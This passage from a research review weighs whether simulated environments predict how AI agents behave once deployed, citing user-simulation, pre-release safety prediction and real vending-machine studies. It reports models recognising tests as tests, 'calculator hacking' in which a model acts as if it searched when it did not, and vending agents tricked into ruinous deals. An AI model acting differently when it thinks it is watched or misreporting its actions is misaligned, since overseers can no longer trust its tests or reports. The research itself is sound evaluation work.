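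One argument for comparing simulations with human precedent is that AI agents will work among people, in markets and institutions that people built, and there is little record yet of institutions run by AI. Unrealistic simulated people can also make a test too easy. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 language models that played users on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The simulated users inflated the agents' success rates and gave uniformly positive feedback, while real users expressed dissatisfaction when they had reason to.

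The opposing argument is that an environment can be accurate for people and still be misleading for AI agents. Human shopkeepers may change prices once a week, while AI agents could change them every minute, and no historical record shows how customers and rivals would respond to that. AI agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour. The model classified at least 98.9 per cent of records from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4 per cent of records from real conversations. A faithful re-enactment of a famous crisis might be just as easy to recognise, and more historical detail would then make the test worse.

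Both arguments can be right, because human records are the best evidence of how customers or depositors respond to familiar actions, but only records of AI agents can show what the agents will do.

Researchers could test how much matching human history matters by running the same agents in a simulated market that matches historical data, in a deliberately inaccurate one and in a real shop. If the accurate market predicted the agents' behaviour in the shop no better than the inaccurate one, matching history would be irrelevant to predicting that behaviour. None of the studies here ran this experiment, but two projects compare simulated and deployed behaviour more directly.

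### Simulated and deployed behaviour compared

Williams and colleagues, at OpenAI, took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They measured how often the replies contained each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then compared these rates with the rates after release. For kinds of misbehaviour that became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84 per cent of the time. Where the method could be compared with OpenAI's existing tests, it was right 92 per cent of the time, while the tests were right 54 per cent of the time.

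Predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. A harder test is whether the simulation predicts better than simply assuming that each rate stays the same as for the previous model. For GPT-5.4, it did so in 11 of 20 categories but not on average. Its worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. This was 21 times as common as predicted. Williams and colleagues trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real software.

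The source of the human messages also mattered. When they came from public conversations from 2023–2024 instead of recent ones, the typical error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. This supports using realistic human behaviour in tests, provided that it is up to date. But the study covers single replies to single users, so it provides little evidence about agents that deal with each other for months.

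For AI agents that use tools, the team drew on records of earlier AI agents. It simulated what would happen when a coding agent ran a command or edited a file, then showed another model a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real. At first, the model chose the simulated session 11.6 per cent of the time. When the simulator could consult the original session, the code and past tool responses, this rose to 49.5 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

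After building Vending-Bench, in which a language model runs a simulated vending-machine business, Andon Labs installed seven real machines run by AI agents in the offices of technology companies. According to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), none made a meaningful profit, even with regular human help. One agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4, sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and agreed to sell a Tesla Cybertruck for $1. In a deployment with several agents, the chief executive agent's messages escalated into talk of a "nuclear" payment crisis, but no other agent tried to overrule it in months of work.

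Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs told PYMNTS that models behave "very differently in real life". But the real machines differed from the simulation in several ways at once. Many customers worked at AI companies and tried to trick the agents every day, and the models are now more than a year old. Andon Labs could test how much the customers mattered by replaying the customers' recorded messages in the simulation and checking whether the same agents gave away the same discounts.
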